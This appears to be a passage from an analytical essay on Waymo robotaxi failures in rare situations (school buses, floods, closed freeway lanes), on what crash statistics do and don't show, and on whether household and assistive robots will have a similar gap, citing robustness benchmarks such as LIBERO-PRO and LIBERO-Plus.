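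The Waymo car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who can advise a car from a distance. A fourth human driver passed the bus. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove on past the extended stop arms, and the driver behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them driven by people, and nobody was hurt.

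The car correctly stopped when it detected what might be a loading school bus, and it asked the assistant the right question. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant got the answer wrong, but the car let one word from a person override what its own sensors suggested.

How much should a "No" count for? Suppose the car's software put the chance that the signals were active at 90%, and remote assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. Before the answer, the odds were 9 to 1 that the signals were active. An assistant says "No" in 2% of cases when they are active and in 98% of cases when they aren't, so after the answer the odds are

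$$\frac{0.90}{0.10} \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 0.18$$

which is a probability of about 16%. Even after a "No" from a very reliable assistant, there would be roughly a one-in-six chance of children boarding. Waiting costs the car a minute at most. On these invented but generous figures, it should have stayed where it was, or asked a second person.

NHTSA had raised this issue with Waymo less than six weeks before the incident in Austin. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December 2025, the agency asked what part remote assistance plays around stopped school buses and what criteria the car or the assistant uses to decide that the car may proceed.

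The NTSB investigation, which also covers the other Austin incidents, was still open in November 2026, and the board had not determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it between early 2027 and early 2028.

### Slowing down for a flood, then driving in

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour, where the water was too deep to drive through. According to Waymo's report to the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept going.

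Here too the sensors detected the water, and the software classed it as possibly impassable. But on faster roads, the software slowed the car instead of stopping it.

Waymo left the report's space for the cause blank. One plausible explanation is that the software learned to slow down and carry on through water because that is nearly always enough. Most water on a road is a puddle, and stopping in a fast lane is dangerous because the car behind may not stop in time. The learned response would fail only when the water was deep, and depth is hard to judge from the surface. Waymo's engineers may equally have written the response by hand, in which case the failure to allow for deep floods was their mistake and not a result of the training data.

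The school-bus defect came with a particular software release, but the flood recall covers all versions from March 2022 to April 2026, a total of 3,791 vehicles. The weakness had apparently existed for four years before this event led to a recall. It is an example of what Koopman calls surprises, problems that a developer can't fix before encountering them.

On the day of the event, Waymo narrowed its cars' *operating limits*, the roads, weather and places in which they may drive. New weather rules and map changes now keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding is likely, but they don't change how a car behaves when it meets a flood. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, describes the final remedy as still under development and requires Waymo to file an amended report once it has one.

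Narrower limits are a sensible stopgap, but they depend on somebody predicting where the water will be. Rules based on the weather won't help when a water main bursts on a dry day, and a car that meets the flooding may still slow down and drive into the water.

### Closed lanes, hidden officers and other cases

The pattern extends beyond buses and floods, as Waymo's other incidents over the same period show.

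| When | Situation | What the car did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From September 2025 | School bus loading or unloading | Stopped or slowed, then passed it | Recall of 3,067 cars; a second NHTSA inquiry; NTSB investigation |
| January 2026 | Child entering the road near a school | Hit the child, who had minor injuries | NHTSA and NTSB investigations |
| March 2026 | Ambulance on its way to a shooting | Blocked the street | The ambulance took another route |
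| April 2026 | Flooded road, 40 mph limit | Slowed, then drove in | Recall of 3,791 cars; narrower operating limits |
| April–May 2026 | Closed freeway ramps and construction zones | Drove past the signs and in | Recall of nearly 3,900 cars |
| October–November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | Entered them at least 11 times | Recall of 4,488 cars; California freeway ban |
| Reported November 2026 | Officer directing traffic, then hidden from view | Collided | Recall of 4,488 cars; software update |

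The two recalls over freeway closures are the clearest evidence that such failures can continue after attempts to correct them. The first came in June, after Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to recognize closures in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo temporarily restricted where the cars could drive. By October they were entering closed lanes again, eight times in just over five weeks. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that the company updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, and that three days later three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

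In another incident, a Waymo car tried to overtake police on the shoulder while they were holding back freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock. California then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, points out that keeping the cars off freeways is also the remedy for the closed-lane recall until the company has a better one.

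In these closures, unlike in the bus and flood cases, the cars seem not to have recognized what was in front of them. Roadworks are also hard to call rare, since they are part of everyday driving, but each site has its own arrangement of cones, signs and workers, which a map made last month won't show.

The recall over manual traffic control is more like the school bus cases. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view, before a collision. A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a truck assumes that the officer is still there and that the last instruction still holds. The car apparently didn't retain the instruction. In the bus and flood cases too, a car began the right response but ended it while the reason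 for it was still present.

Not everything in the table should be counted as a failure in an uncommon situation. According to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, Waymo says that the child in Santa Monica "suddenly entered the roadway" from behind an SUV. That is close to Schmidt and colleagues' example of a danger that need not be a corner case. NHTSA has opened an investigation (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026) and NTSB is also investigating, so it is too early to say whether a careful driver would have avoided the child.

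The ambulance was heading to a shooting in Austin on 1 March, in which a gunman killed three people and injured 15. A video of the blocked street spread widely, but Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the encounter did not significantly hinder the response.

All of these cars belong to Waymo, so the table can't show whether its competitors do better or worse. Other companies' cars have failed too. In 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over.

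### What the crash figures measure

Waymo responds to reports of such failures by citing its crash record. It says its cars are in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers repeats in an article about the recalls. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

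Both figures come from Waymo, and both compare two rates:

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{driverless crashes per mile}}{\text{human crashes per mile}}$$

Twelve times fewer crashes is a reduction of about 92%, and a reduction of 95% means one crash for every twenty that human drivers would have had. Waymo's crashes are fairly easy to count, since the company owns the cars and records everything they do. The number that human drivers would have had is an estimate, which depends on which human drivers, roads and hours the company compares itself with, and on how many human crashes go unreported.

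Operating limits complicate the estimate further. People drive through storms and on freeways under construction, while Waymo's cars now avoid many flood-prone roads and all freeways. When the company stops doing a hard kind of driving, its future record excludes that driving, so a fair benchmark has to exclude it for humans too. Waymo describes its benchmarks as statistically comparable. Even if the human rate were half of Waymo's estimate, the 95% reduction would fall only to 90%.

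Deaths are too rare for the mileage so far to show whether driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Suppose human drivers in comparable conditions cause one death every 100 million miles, which is close to the US average. An equally dangerous driverless fleet would cause two deaths in 200 million miles on average, and the chance of it causing none would be $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. A record of no deaths over that distance would therefore be only modest evidence that the cars kill fewer people. The chance of such a fleet causing no deaths would fall to 5% at about 300 million miles.

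### Can a safer fleet fail this badly?

It can, because common situations dominate a crash rate just as they dominate the average error in training. Suppose human drivers crash at the same rate in all situations, and call that rate 1. A driverless fleet has a twentieth of that rate in 99.9% of situations but is ten times *worse* than people in the other 0.1%:

| | Common situations (99.9%) | Rare situations (0.1%) | Overall |
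|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Driverless fleet | 0.05 | 10 | 0.06 |

Overall, this fleet has 94% fewer crashes than human drivers. Videos of its failures in rare situations would rightly alarm people, but replacing the fleet with human drivers would cause about seventeen times as many crashes. Driverless cars eliminate drunk driving and phone use at the wheel, which happen in ordinary driving, where most miles are driven. This is a strong argument for driverless cars, and the recalls don't refute it.

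The crash figures also don't measure how often the cars passed the buses illegally, because a pass that ends safely isn't counted as a crash. Waymo says in the recall report that no collision resulted from the defect and that the cars could still detect and avoid people as they passed.

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman accepts that a robotaxi should be better than a human driver but objects to the way Waymo uses that principle. Cameras have recorded the cars passing stopped school buses dozens of times, he writes, and he expects many more cases in places where buses have no cameras. By the time he wrote this, Waymo had twice promised that it had fixed the problem.

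The average should not settle the matter, partly because the possible harm is so severe. The absence of collisions is only partly reassuring because there were so few incidents. Even if each illegal pass had a 20% chance of hitting someone, 12 passes in a row would end safely about 7% of the time. The true risk is surely far lower, given that five human drivers passed the bus on East Oltorf Street during one short stop without hitting anyone. But the people exposed to it are children who have been taught that traffic stops for the bus.

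One person passing a school bus tells us little about the next driver, but Waymo's cars all run the same software, and the company estimated that 100% of the 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect. A failure that occurs once in 10 million miles would happen about every five weeks in a fleet driving two million miles a week, and twice a week in a fleet driving ten times as far. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars. Shared software also let the company update the whole fleet in under two weeks, which nobody could do with 3,067 human drivers, though this only helps if the update works.

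Public acceptance of driverless cars can depend on how they behave in particular situations, and officials may act before the crash rate rises. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving at school hours although no car had hit a student at a bus stop, and California closed its freeways to the company over incidents in which, by Waymo's account, no one was injured.

If Waymo's cars are as much safer than human drivers on freeways as the company says they are overall, the ban could increase injuries by moving passengers into cars driven by people. Whether it does depends on the crash rate on freeways, which can't be determined from the overall figure.

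Judging Waymo's school-bus record requires knowing how often its cars meet a loading school bus. The 12 citations that Waymo reported fell within about seven weeks, or roughly 14 million miles of driving, which is about one for every 1.2 million miles. If a car meets a loading school bus once every 10,000 miles, that is one citation for every 120 buses, but if it meets one only every 100,000 miles, it is one for every 12. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus.

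## The argument that assistive robots will have the same gap

Waymo's cars handle ordinary driving well but have repeatedly mishandled school buses, floods and closed lanes. Several researchers expect a similar gap in *assistive robots*, which help people with daily tasks at home, in care or at work. Pieced together from their different versions, the argument runs:

1. Assistive robots learn what to do largely from examples, as driverless cars do.
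2. Homes and many workplaces are open-ended, so nobody can list everything that might happen in them.
3. The situations there have a long tail, so a robot will keep meeting kinds that its training data lacked.
4. Some errors in those situations do serious harm.
5. Therefore a robot that works well on ordinary days will fail on some unusual ones, and some of those failures will hurt people.

The argument's premises are about robots, and the record of driverless cars supports the inference from them to the conclusion, because similar premises held for driving and the failures followed. A difference between driving a car and helping in a home therefore matters only if it weakens a premise or lets robots avoid such failures in a way that cars can't.

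### Who makes it

In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes a 2016 interview in which he said that learning by brute force would not extend to "domestic robots in the home or driving in the streets". He gave the example of a car encountering a parade. Even someone who has seen few parades can reason that it is best to stop and wait because there are many people around, whereas a car with little data on parades might not even recognize the crowd as people.

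Marcus repeated the point in *Sub-Optimal*, his response to Tesla's 2022 demonstration of its Optimus humanoid. He asked how the robot would decide what is safe in a home full of unfamiliar objects, with people and pets coming and going. He blames the way neural networks learn. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he argues that handling outliers often means generalizing beyond the space of the training examples, and that the "localism" of training makes this hard.

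His record of predictions about driverless cars is mixed. In 2023 he conceded that snow and rain had become less of a problem, but he called it "insane" to scale up without a solution to edge cases. Waymo has since scaled up, and by its own account its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Edge cases kept causing trouble, as he predicted, but they didn't stop the cars from being useful. If robots follow the same course, people will buy them and benefit from them even though the gap remains.

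Koopman also argues that robots will have this gap, but he wants to address it with safety engineering and human help around existing AI, rather than with the different kind of AI that Marcus wants. Koopman's book *Embodied AI Safety* (2025) uses robotaxis as the worked example for any machine that acts physically, and on the Embedded podcast episode *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, he told listeners to "generalize to what you are doing" from his car examples. *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (James, 2026) reports a conference talk in which Koopman extended the point to household robots and humanoids. In slides for another 2026 talk, he called it "impracticable" to train physical AI on enough edge cases for real-world use.

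In *Beyond the CES hype*, the computer-vision researcher Jason Corso (2026) expects home robots to meet "far more unexpected scenarios" than cars do, because every building has its own layout and every household its own habits.

Benali and Caleb-Solly (2024), in *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World*, reach a similar place without mentioning cars. They made videos of an assistive robot in four situations:

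| What the robot is doing | What puzzles it | How the scene ends |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching an item from a table | Two rollators (wheeled walking frames) block its path | The person suggests moving a rollator |
| Talking with someone | It can't make out the person's speech | The person communicates in another way |
| Approaching someone | The person faces away and doesn't respond | The robot leaves after a while |
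| Fetching medicine | It finds several boxes | It asks for help, then brings the right box |

These situations are ordinary. A rollator is often in the way in the home of someone who needs such a robot. Benali and Caleb-Solly conclude that no training or algorithm can cover every scenario, so a robot must be able to ask for help. The videos illustrate the problem but don't measure how often it arises. The third scene also shows a weakness in relying on requests for help. Benali and Caleb-Solly point out that the person may be asleep or may have lost consciousness. In the second case, leaving is about the worst thing the robot could do.

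### Where a robot's job is harder

Cars collect recordings of driving wherever they go. A robot company has to put machines into people's homes to get comparable data. Corso warns that training them there means sending a record of when a family eats and how its members settle arguments to the cloud.

Developers make up the shortfall with data from other sources. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab for the safety of physical AI, report that 97.6% of the examples in π0.5's training mixture came from other robots, web images and hand-annotated labels. The model worked in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data, so data from other sources helps with ordinary tasks. It is less likely to help with hazards that are also rare in that data.

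Drivers also share a set of rules, though the rules have exceptions. Koopman's example is a driver who crosses a double yellow line to get round a fallen tree, which is fine if nobody is coming. In a home there is often no shared rule. Benali and Caleb-Solly mention making tea, which people do differently even within one culture, and knowing when it is polite to interrupt. Someone with a long-term illness may want the same task done differently on a tired day. A demonstration that was right in one home can therefore be wrong in another, or in the same home a week later.

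Unlike a car, a general household robot has many tasks. Suppose it performs 50 tasks with 200 kinds of object, and 20 household conditions matter, such as a toddler living there. That makes 200,000 combinations of one task, one kind of object and one condition. The robot doesn't need a demonstration of each combination, because most call for much the same movements. But a few, like the pill bottle and the toddler, call for different behavior, and the developer has to find them.

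Assistive robots also have to touch people, which makes safety harder to check. Alt and colleagues observe that safety in driving centers on avoiding collisions, while most physical tasks require contact. Waymo's separate software can reject a path because the car would hit something, but a robot helping someone out of the bath needs a more complex check. The grip that steadies one person may bruise another, and letting go may be even worse. According to Alt and colleagues, existing safety standards are designed to prevent forceful collisions, so most jobs that involve contact currently need fences or similar equipment. A fence would separate an assistive robot from the person it is supposed to help.

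Robot failures in homes will also have few witnesses. Much of what the public knows about how Waymo's cars behave around school buses comes from cameras on the buses. If a robot fails to give a pill to a person with dementia at home, perhaps nobody will notice, and the developer won't be able to learn from the mistake.

### Where it is easier

A robot can do its work slowly. A two-tonne car at 40 miles an hour has a kinetic energy ($\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$) of about 320,000 joules. A 50-kilogram robot moving at one metre a second has 25. Makers can soften the blow further. 1X's NEO, a humanoid designed for homes, has a soft fabric covering, according to *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*

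Developers can also cap a robot's speed, force and torque, a safeguard that the engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) describes for robots near workers. The cap is especially useful in uncommon situations because it works whether or not the robot recognizes them. But it limits only the harm done by impact. Corso's examples of catastrophic mistakes are a burner left on, a missed pill and a fall in the shower. A force limit wouldn't prevent the first two, and it could contribute to a fall if it keeps the robot from gripping hard enough to hold someone who slips.

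A robot also usually has more time to decide than a car does. A car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger, but a robot that is unsure about a pill bottle can hold it for a minute while a slower model works out what to do. A robot has less time if it is supporting someone's weight, or if it is a humanoid that would fall over if it stopped mid-step.

An assistive robot can often ask somebody who knows the home. A resident is better able to say which tablets are theirs than a remote assistant in Michigan is to judge a street in Texas. But many of the people who most need an assistive robot would find it hard to answer. Benali and Caleb-Solly discuss users with memory loss and users whose speech has changed after a stroke.

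Having a robot ask is at least better than relying on someone to watch it. Koopman told Embedded that after a car has stopped correctly at a thousand red lights, the person supervising it isn't ready for the one it runs. Someone supervising a robot that has put away a thousand plates correctly would presumably be just as unprepared for a mistake.

Finally, a robot or its maker can refuse tasks, whereas a car in traffic has to deal with whatever is at the next junction. A manufacturer can let a robot do laundry but forbid it to touch medicines. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* explains that many current robots already have one job in a well-defined space. Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit, for instance, carries totes in warehouses. Corso favors taking one problem at a time in homes too, as carmakers did when they went from cruise control to lane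 following.

Restricting a robot's tasks helps more than the other advantages because it makes the robot's world less open-ended, but it also gives up much of what would make a general household robot worth having. Uncommon situations can still arise in a narrow task, such as when a robot that does only laundry finds a cat asleep in the washing machine.

### A hundred mistakes a day

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, consider a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day. The number of mistakes is

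$$10{,}000 \times (1 - 0.99) = 100$$

a day. In a factory that could be costly, they write, and in a hospital it could be deadly.

Corso asks for 99.999%. Koopman says that 99% is great for machine learning but leaves "six more nines to go" where lives are at stake. Neither specifies what the percentage should count. If it counts movements, the targets compare like this:

| Success rate | Errors by one robot making 10,000 movements a day |
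|---|---|
| 99% | 100 a day |
| 99.999% | 1 every 10 days |
| 99.999999% | 1 every 27 years |

A robot's success rate per movement can be much higher than its success rate per task. If a task takes 50 movements, a robot that succeeds at 99% of movements makes all 50 without a slip only $0.99^{50} \approx 61\%$ of the time. Unless it can correct its slips, it will fail at about four tasks in ten.

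Such a robot would not work well on ordinary days. The calculation therefore shows that 99% is too low, but it is poor evidence for a gap between common and uncommon situations. Developers will see and fix errors that happen a hundred times a day first.

Suppose instead that a robot makes no mistakes on ordinary days but mishandles one dangerous situation that a household meets once in five years, such as an open pill bottle near a toddler. Over those five years it makes about 18 million movements. If one of them is wrong, its success rate is above 99.99999%, far better than Corso's target. Yet 100,000 such robots would mishandle the situation 20,000 times a year. That is a realistic number of robots, since Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that makers will ship around 82,000 humanoids in 2026.

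Counting errors also ignores how much they differ. Let $n$ be the number of movements a day and $\varepsilon$ the share that are errors. Let $h$ be the share of errors that would do serious harm if nobody stepped in, and $r$ the share of those that the robot or a person puts right in time. The expected number of serious harms a day is

$$H = n\,\varepsilon\,h\,(1 - r)$$

Here are two invented robots, each making 10,000 movements a day:

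| | Clumsy robot | Smooth robot |
|---|---|---|
| Errors a day ($n\varepsilon$) | 100 | 1 |
| Share that would do serious harm ($h$) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of those put right in time ($r$) | 99% | 50% |
| Serious harm | Once in 27 years | Once in 5.5 years |

The clumsy robot makes a hundred times as many errors as the smooth one but does a fifth of the harm. It drops socks and knocks over cups where people can see. The smooth robot rarely errs, and an owner would probably trust it more. But when it does err, it may bring the wrong tablets, and nobody notices until someone has swallowed them.

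How easily an error can be reversed depends partly on how soon someone notices it. Anyone who sees a lit burner within a few minutes can turn it off, and a late pill is often harmless, but a broken hip can't be undone however soon someone notices.

### Do general-purpose models change the comparison?

Some roboticists think that cars are the wrong precedent. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel asked Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, why robots wouldn't take as long as driverless cars, which Google began working on in 2009. Levine replied that machine-learned perception now generalizes far better than it did then. He called this an argument for "2025 being a better year than 2009", not for robotics being easier, and he considers handling objects in some ways "a much, much harder problem" than driving.

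Levine also argued that a robot can make a mistake washing dishes, correct it and learn from it, whereas mistakes on the road are often too serious for that. Similarly, many parents would let a child wash dishes without constant supervision, but no sensible parent would let a teenager learn to drive alone. He also thinks that large language and vision-language models supply common sense, which he describes as making reasonable guesses about what might happen without experiencing it first. They can predict what may happen to someone who walks past a sign warning of a slippery floor, which no driverless car could do in 2009. His median estimate was that robots would run households on their own in about five years.

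Google's *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models* similarly says that a robot running these models can handle unfamiliar objects, places and requests without extra training. In its example, a robot that had never seen anything related to basketball slam-dunked a toy ball on its first try. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* adds that robots can now track their own progress and "adapt if something goes wrong".

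If these accounts are right, the long tail matters less because of what the models learned from text and pictures. Marcus's parade is no longer a good example, since any current vision-language model can recognize one.

But the slam dunk was one attempt at a harmless task. In The Peterman Post's interview *Sergey Levine*, Levine said that generalization is about performance across many trials, and that a single demonstration seldom makes clear how well a robot generalizes. He also listed a practical way of transferring common sense to robots as a major step still to come. In the household-hazard tests by Chang and colleagues, most models recognized the hazards but often failed to act on them, which shows why this transfer is a separate step.

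Levine also described two mistakes by his company's robots. One robot was putting away utensils, couldn't open the drawer, and started putting them in the oven next to it. Another was washing plates and keeping notes on which ones it had done. It dropped a plate on the floor, moved its base, which put the plate out of sight, and counted the plate as clean.

He finds such mistakes interesting because a child might make them, which suggests that the robot has some understanding of the task. That is reasonable, but the mistakes also weaken his point about learning from mistakes, because a robot can't correct an error it has recorded as a success. Some mistakes are also easy to correct only for a limited time. A plastic spatula left in the oven, for example, has to be removed before someone turns the oven on.

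Alt and colleagues argue against the stronger view that superintelligent language models will simply solve robotics. They say robotics isn't a single problem, because acting in the world takes many different abilities, and they expect developers to deploy robots while the models are still acquiring those abilities. The argument about uncommon situations applies to that transition, however short it turns out to be.

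### Which premises are secure

The premise about similar methods is well established for the newest robots, which learn from demonstrations as π0.5 does. It doesn't cover most robots now in use, including many of the roughly 5 million industrial robots that Rachman and colleagues count, because most are single-purpose machines that repeat the same task. The comparison with driverless cars may also make robots look more reliable than they are, since Waymo's cars have detailed maps and a separate check on every path, and π0.5 has neither.

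Homes are open-ended, but some workplaces are more structured, and Levine expects robots to succeed sooner in those, where tasks are more predictable and the people nearby are trained. Evidence from robots isn't needed to show that some rare errors do serious harm, because people already make the same errors with medicines and stoves.

The long-tail part of the argument is less certain. Homes surely have a long tail of uncommon situations, but nobody has measured how heavy it is, and the earlier arithmetic showed that the result depends a lot on this. A developer could start measuring it by applying the Good–Turing estimate to its robots' logs.

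The conclusion also rests on an unproven assumption that general knowledge, force limits, narrow tasks and asking for help will not, even together, close the gap. Levine is betting that common sense and practice will close much of it. Koopman expects machines to keep needing people for edge cases. Driverless cars' record on the road so far supports him, though those cars can't stop for a minute to work out what to do.

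Researchers could test the conclusion by taking robots that do well on ordinary days and putting them in kinds of situations, including dangerous ones, that the makers had kept out of all the robot data. They would need to count harmful errors separately from minor ones, such as dropping a sock, and to put careful human helpers in the same situations, because people also do worse when something is new to them. If the robots' rate of harmful errors hardly rose, or rose no more than the helpers' did, the argument would be wrong about those robots.

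Such a test has to be large. If robots get through $m$ independent situations with no harmful error, researchers can be 95% confident only that the true rate of harmful errors is below about $3/m$. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 situations without a harmful error. The test would have to use dolls or simulations in place of toddlers.

A low overall injury rate would not refute the argument, because that rate mostly reflects ordinary days, just as Waymo's crash figures mostly reflect ordinary driving. One terrible accident would not confirm the argument either, since accidents also happen on ordinary days.

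## How robots perform outside the conditions they were trained in

Most measurements of how robots cope with change come from simulation, where researchers can alter one detail of a scene and keep everything else the same. The usual starting point is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves groceries, bowls and other household objects. Developers train a policy on recordings of these tasks and then test it on the same tasks. By late 2025, most policies succeeded more than 95% of the time.

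*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains why those scores mean little by themselves. The test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects start in slightly different places, often too close to the original for a person to notice the change. The paper tested three models (OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5) with larger changes, giving each model 50 attempts at each task. When the objects in one group of tasks were moved, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero, and π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once an object had moved more than 0.2 of the simulator's units of length, while π0.5 kept succeeding up to about 0.4.

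In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues put a can of alphabet soup where the dressing usually stood, the robot picked up the soup. When they took the dressing away and left nothing in its place, the robot closed its gripper on empty air. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", it fetched the dressing as usual.

The robot seems to have learned to reach for a particular place rather than for the dressing itself. The dressing always stood in about the same place during training, so the policy could use that place as its cue. This is stronger evidence than the story about pedestrians in yellow clothing because here the researchers changed one thing at a time.

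These policies, though, had been adapted to only a few tabletop scenes. A robot trained in many kitchens can't succeed by memorizing where the dressing is. The drop to zero shows that a high score can hide memorization, but it is a poor basis for predicting how household robots will perform.

### Seven kinds of change

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on the same tasks with seven kinds of change. The benchmark has 10,030 test tasks, according to *See What Matters* (2026). The averages below are simple means of the ten models' success rates.

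| What changed | Average of ten models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.6% | 97.6% | 76.5% |
| Background textures | 67.5% | 92.5% | 14.5% |
| Wording of the instruction | 65.3% | 83.6% | 26.8% |
| Lighting | 61.0% | 91.6% | 4.4% |
| Extra objects, or the target moved | 60.9% | 77.1% | 31.6% |
| Blur and other image noise | 50.8% | 79.4% | 12.2% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 30.5% | 50.3% | 4.1% |
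| Position of the fixed camera | 28.5% | 66.4% | 0.3% |

Some of the difference between models comes from hardware. Some models use only a fixed camera that looks at the scene from outside, while others also have a camera on the robot's wrist. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the fixed camera, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. With both cameras blacked out, they almost never succeeded. Adding a second camera is an inexpensive way to cope with bad lighting, but it doesn't improve a model's understanding of the task.

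A robot that still succeeds when its instructions are reworded may not be following them. Rewording reduced the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, one of the better models, by only 15.6 percentage points. To find out why, Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction, and on one group of tasks it did about as well as before. When they then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped nearly to zero because the robot tended to go on fetching the original object.

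So the model coped with unusual wording largely by ignoring the words. That works when the scene alone shows which task to do, as it does in most of the training data. It fails when someone asks for something other than the usual action, and in an uncommon situation the instruction may be the robot's only sign that the usual action is wrong. For example, a robot that ignores wording may move a resident's tablets after being told "leave those tablets where they are."

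### When two things change

Real homes don't change one detail at a time. To measure what happens when two changes coincide, Fei and colleagues take the covariance between the two changes among successful attempts. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. The covariance has the same sign as

$$s_{11}\,s_{00} - s_{10}\,s_{01}$$

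If this is zero, each change reduces performance by the same proportion whether or not the other is present. If it is negative, the two changes together reduce performance more than their separate effects would suggest.

Suppose a robot succeeds 95% of the time in the original scene, 80% with the camera moved and 70% with the target moved. If the two changes don't interact, it should succeed in $0.80 \times 0.70 / 0.95 \approx 59\%$ of attempts when both have moved. If it succeeds in only 30%, the developer has found a weakness that could not be seen by testing each change separately. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) cites experiments in which models failed under combined changes although they had completed the same task under each change alone.

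Testing combinations of changes soon becomes impractical. *Colosseum V2* (2026) has 19 kinds of change, which make 171 pairs and more than half a million combinations of all sizes. It includes one condition that applies every change at once. This is a sensible stress test, but a failure doesn't show which combination caused it.

The newest policies handle the LIBERO-Plus changes much better. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026), which predicts how a scene will change as well as what to do in it, scored 87.8% overall, and π0.5 scored 85.7%. When the arm started in an unfamiliar pose, ΔWAM succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with 50.3% for the best of the ten models a year earlier. New camera positions and large rearrangements of the objects remained harder.

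That is fast progress, and it weakens any argument based on the 2025 figures. But ΔWAM still failed nearly seven times as often on the altered tasks as on the original ones (12.2% compared with 1.8%). Comparisons between policies also need care, because LIBERO-Plus comes with more than 20,000 successful recordings that developers can train on. A moved camera is no longer an uncommon situation for a policy that was trained with moved cameras.

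*LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer test of the same family, compares each policy's score in disturbed scenes with its own score in undisturbed ones. This helps to distinguish policies that are easily disrupted from those that are bad at the tasks to begin with. In the LIBERO-Plus results, OpenVLA-OFT beats π0-fast, a version of π0, on the original tasks, by 97.1% to 85.5%. But OpenVLA-OFT is more fragile when the camera moves, keeping 61% of its successes while π0-fast keeps 78%.

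### Homes the robot has never seen

Black and colleagues at Physical Intelligence tested the π0.5 model under more realistic conditions, running every experiment in places that were not in the training data. They used mock homes for controlled comparisons and three real homes for the final trials. The model succeeded more often as they added homes to the training data, and with about a hundred it performed nearly as well as a version trained on data from the test homes.

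This is the best evidence that robots can do more than memorize. Floor plans, furniture and dishes vary from home to home, and a hundred homes seem to have been enough for the model to handle much of that variety, at least for the tidying jobs in the trials.

A robot learns much less about hazards from the same hundred homes. If a household condition matters in one home out of 200, there is only a 39% chance that a collection of 100 homes includes it ($1 - 0.995^{100}$). Even if one does, the robot can learn how to respond only if a demonstrator was doing the relevant task at the time and acted differently because of the condition. Every recording made in a kitchen shows its layout, but hardly any show an open bottle of tablets on the floor. Adding homes therefore improves a robot's handling of new rooms much faster than its handling of rare dangers.

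Long jobs are a separate difficulty. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, a model could put a bowl on a stove or turn the stove on, but failed when given both tasks in a single instruction. The BEHAVIOR challenge covers 50 long household jobs in simulation. In 2025 its winning team earned about a quarter of the available credit, including partial credit for unfinished jobs. Those robots failed mostly at things that are normal in any household.

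### Language models take over the controls

In autumn 2026, general-purpose language models overtook models built for robots on several benchmarks. The language models typically control a robot by writing and running code, looking at the result through the robot's cameras, and trying again. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks into a single rating, in which language models hold the first two places.

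A difference in rating corresponds to odds:

$$\text{odds that A outscores B} = 10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}$$

π0 has a rating of about 1250 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 2051, so the odds that Astra does better on a given benchmark are about 100 to 1. For two years, the leading policy's odds against π0 took roughly five months to double. Since September 2026 the doubling time has been closer to five weeks.

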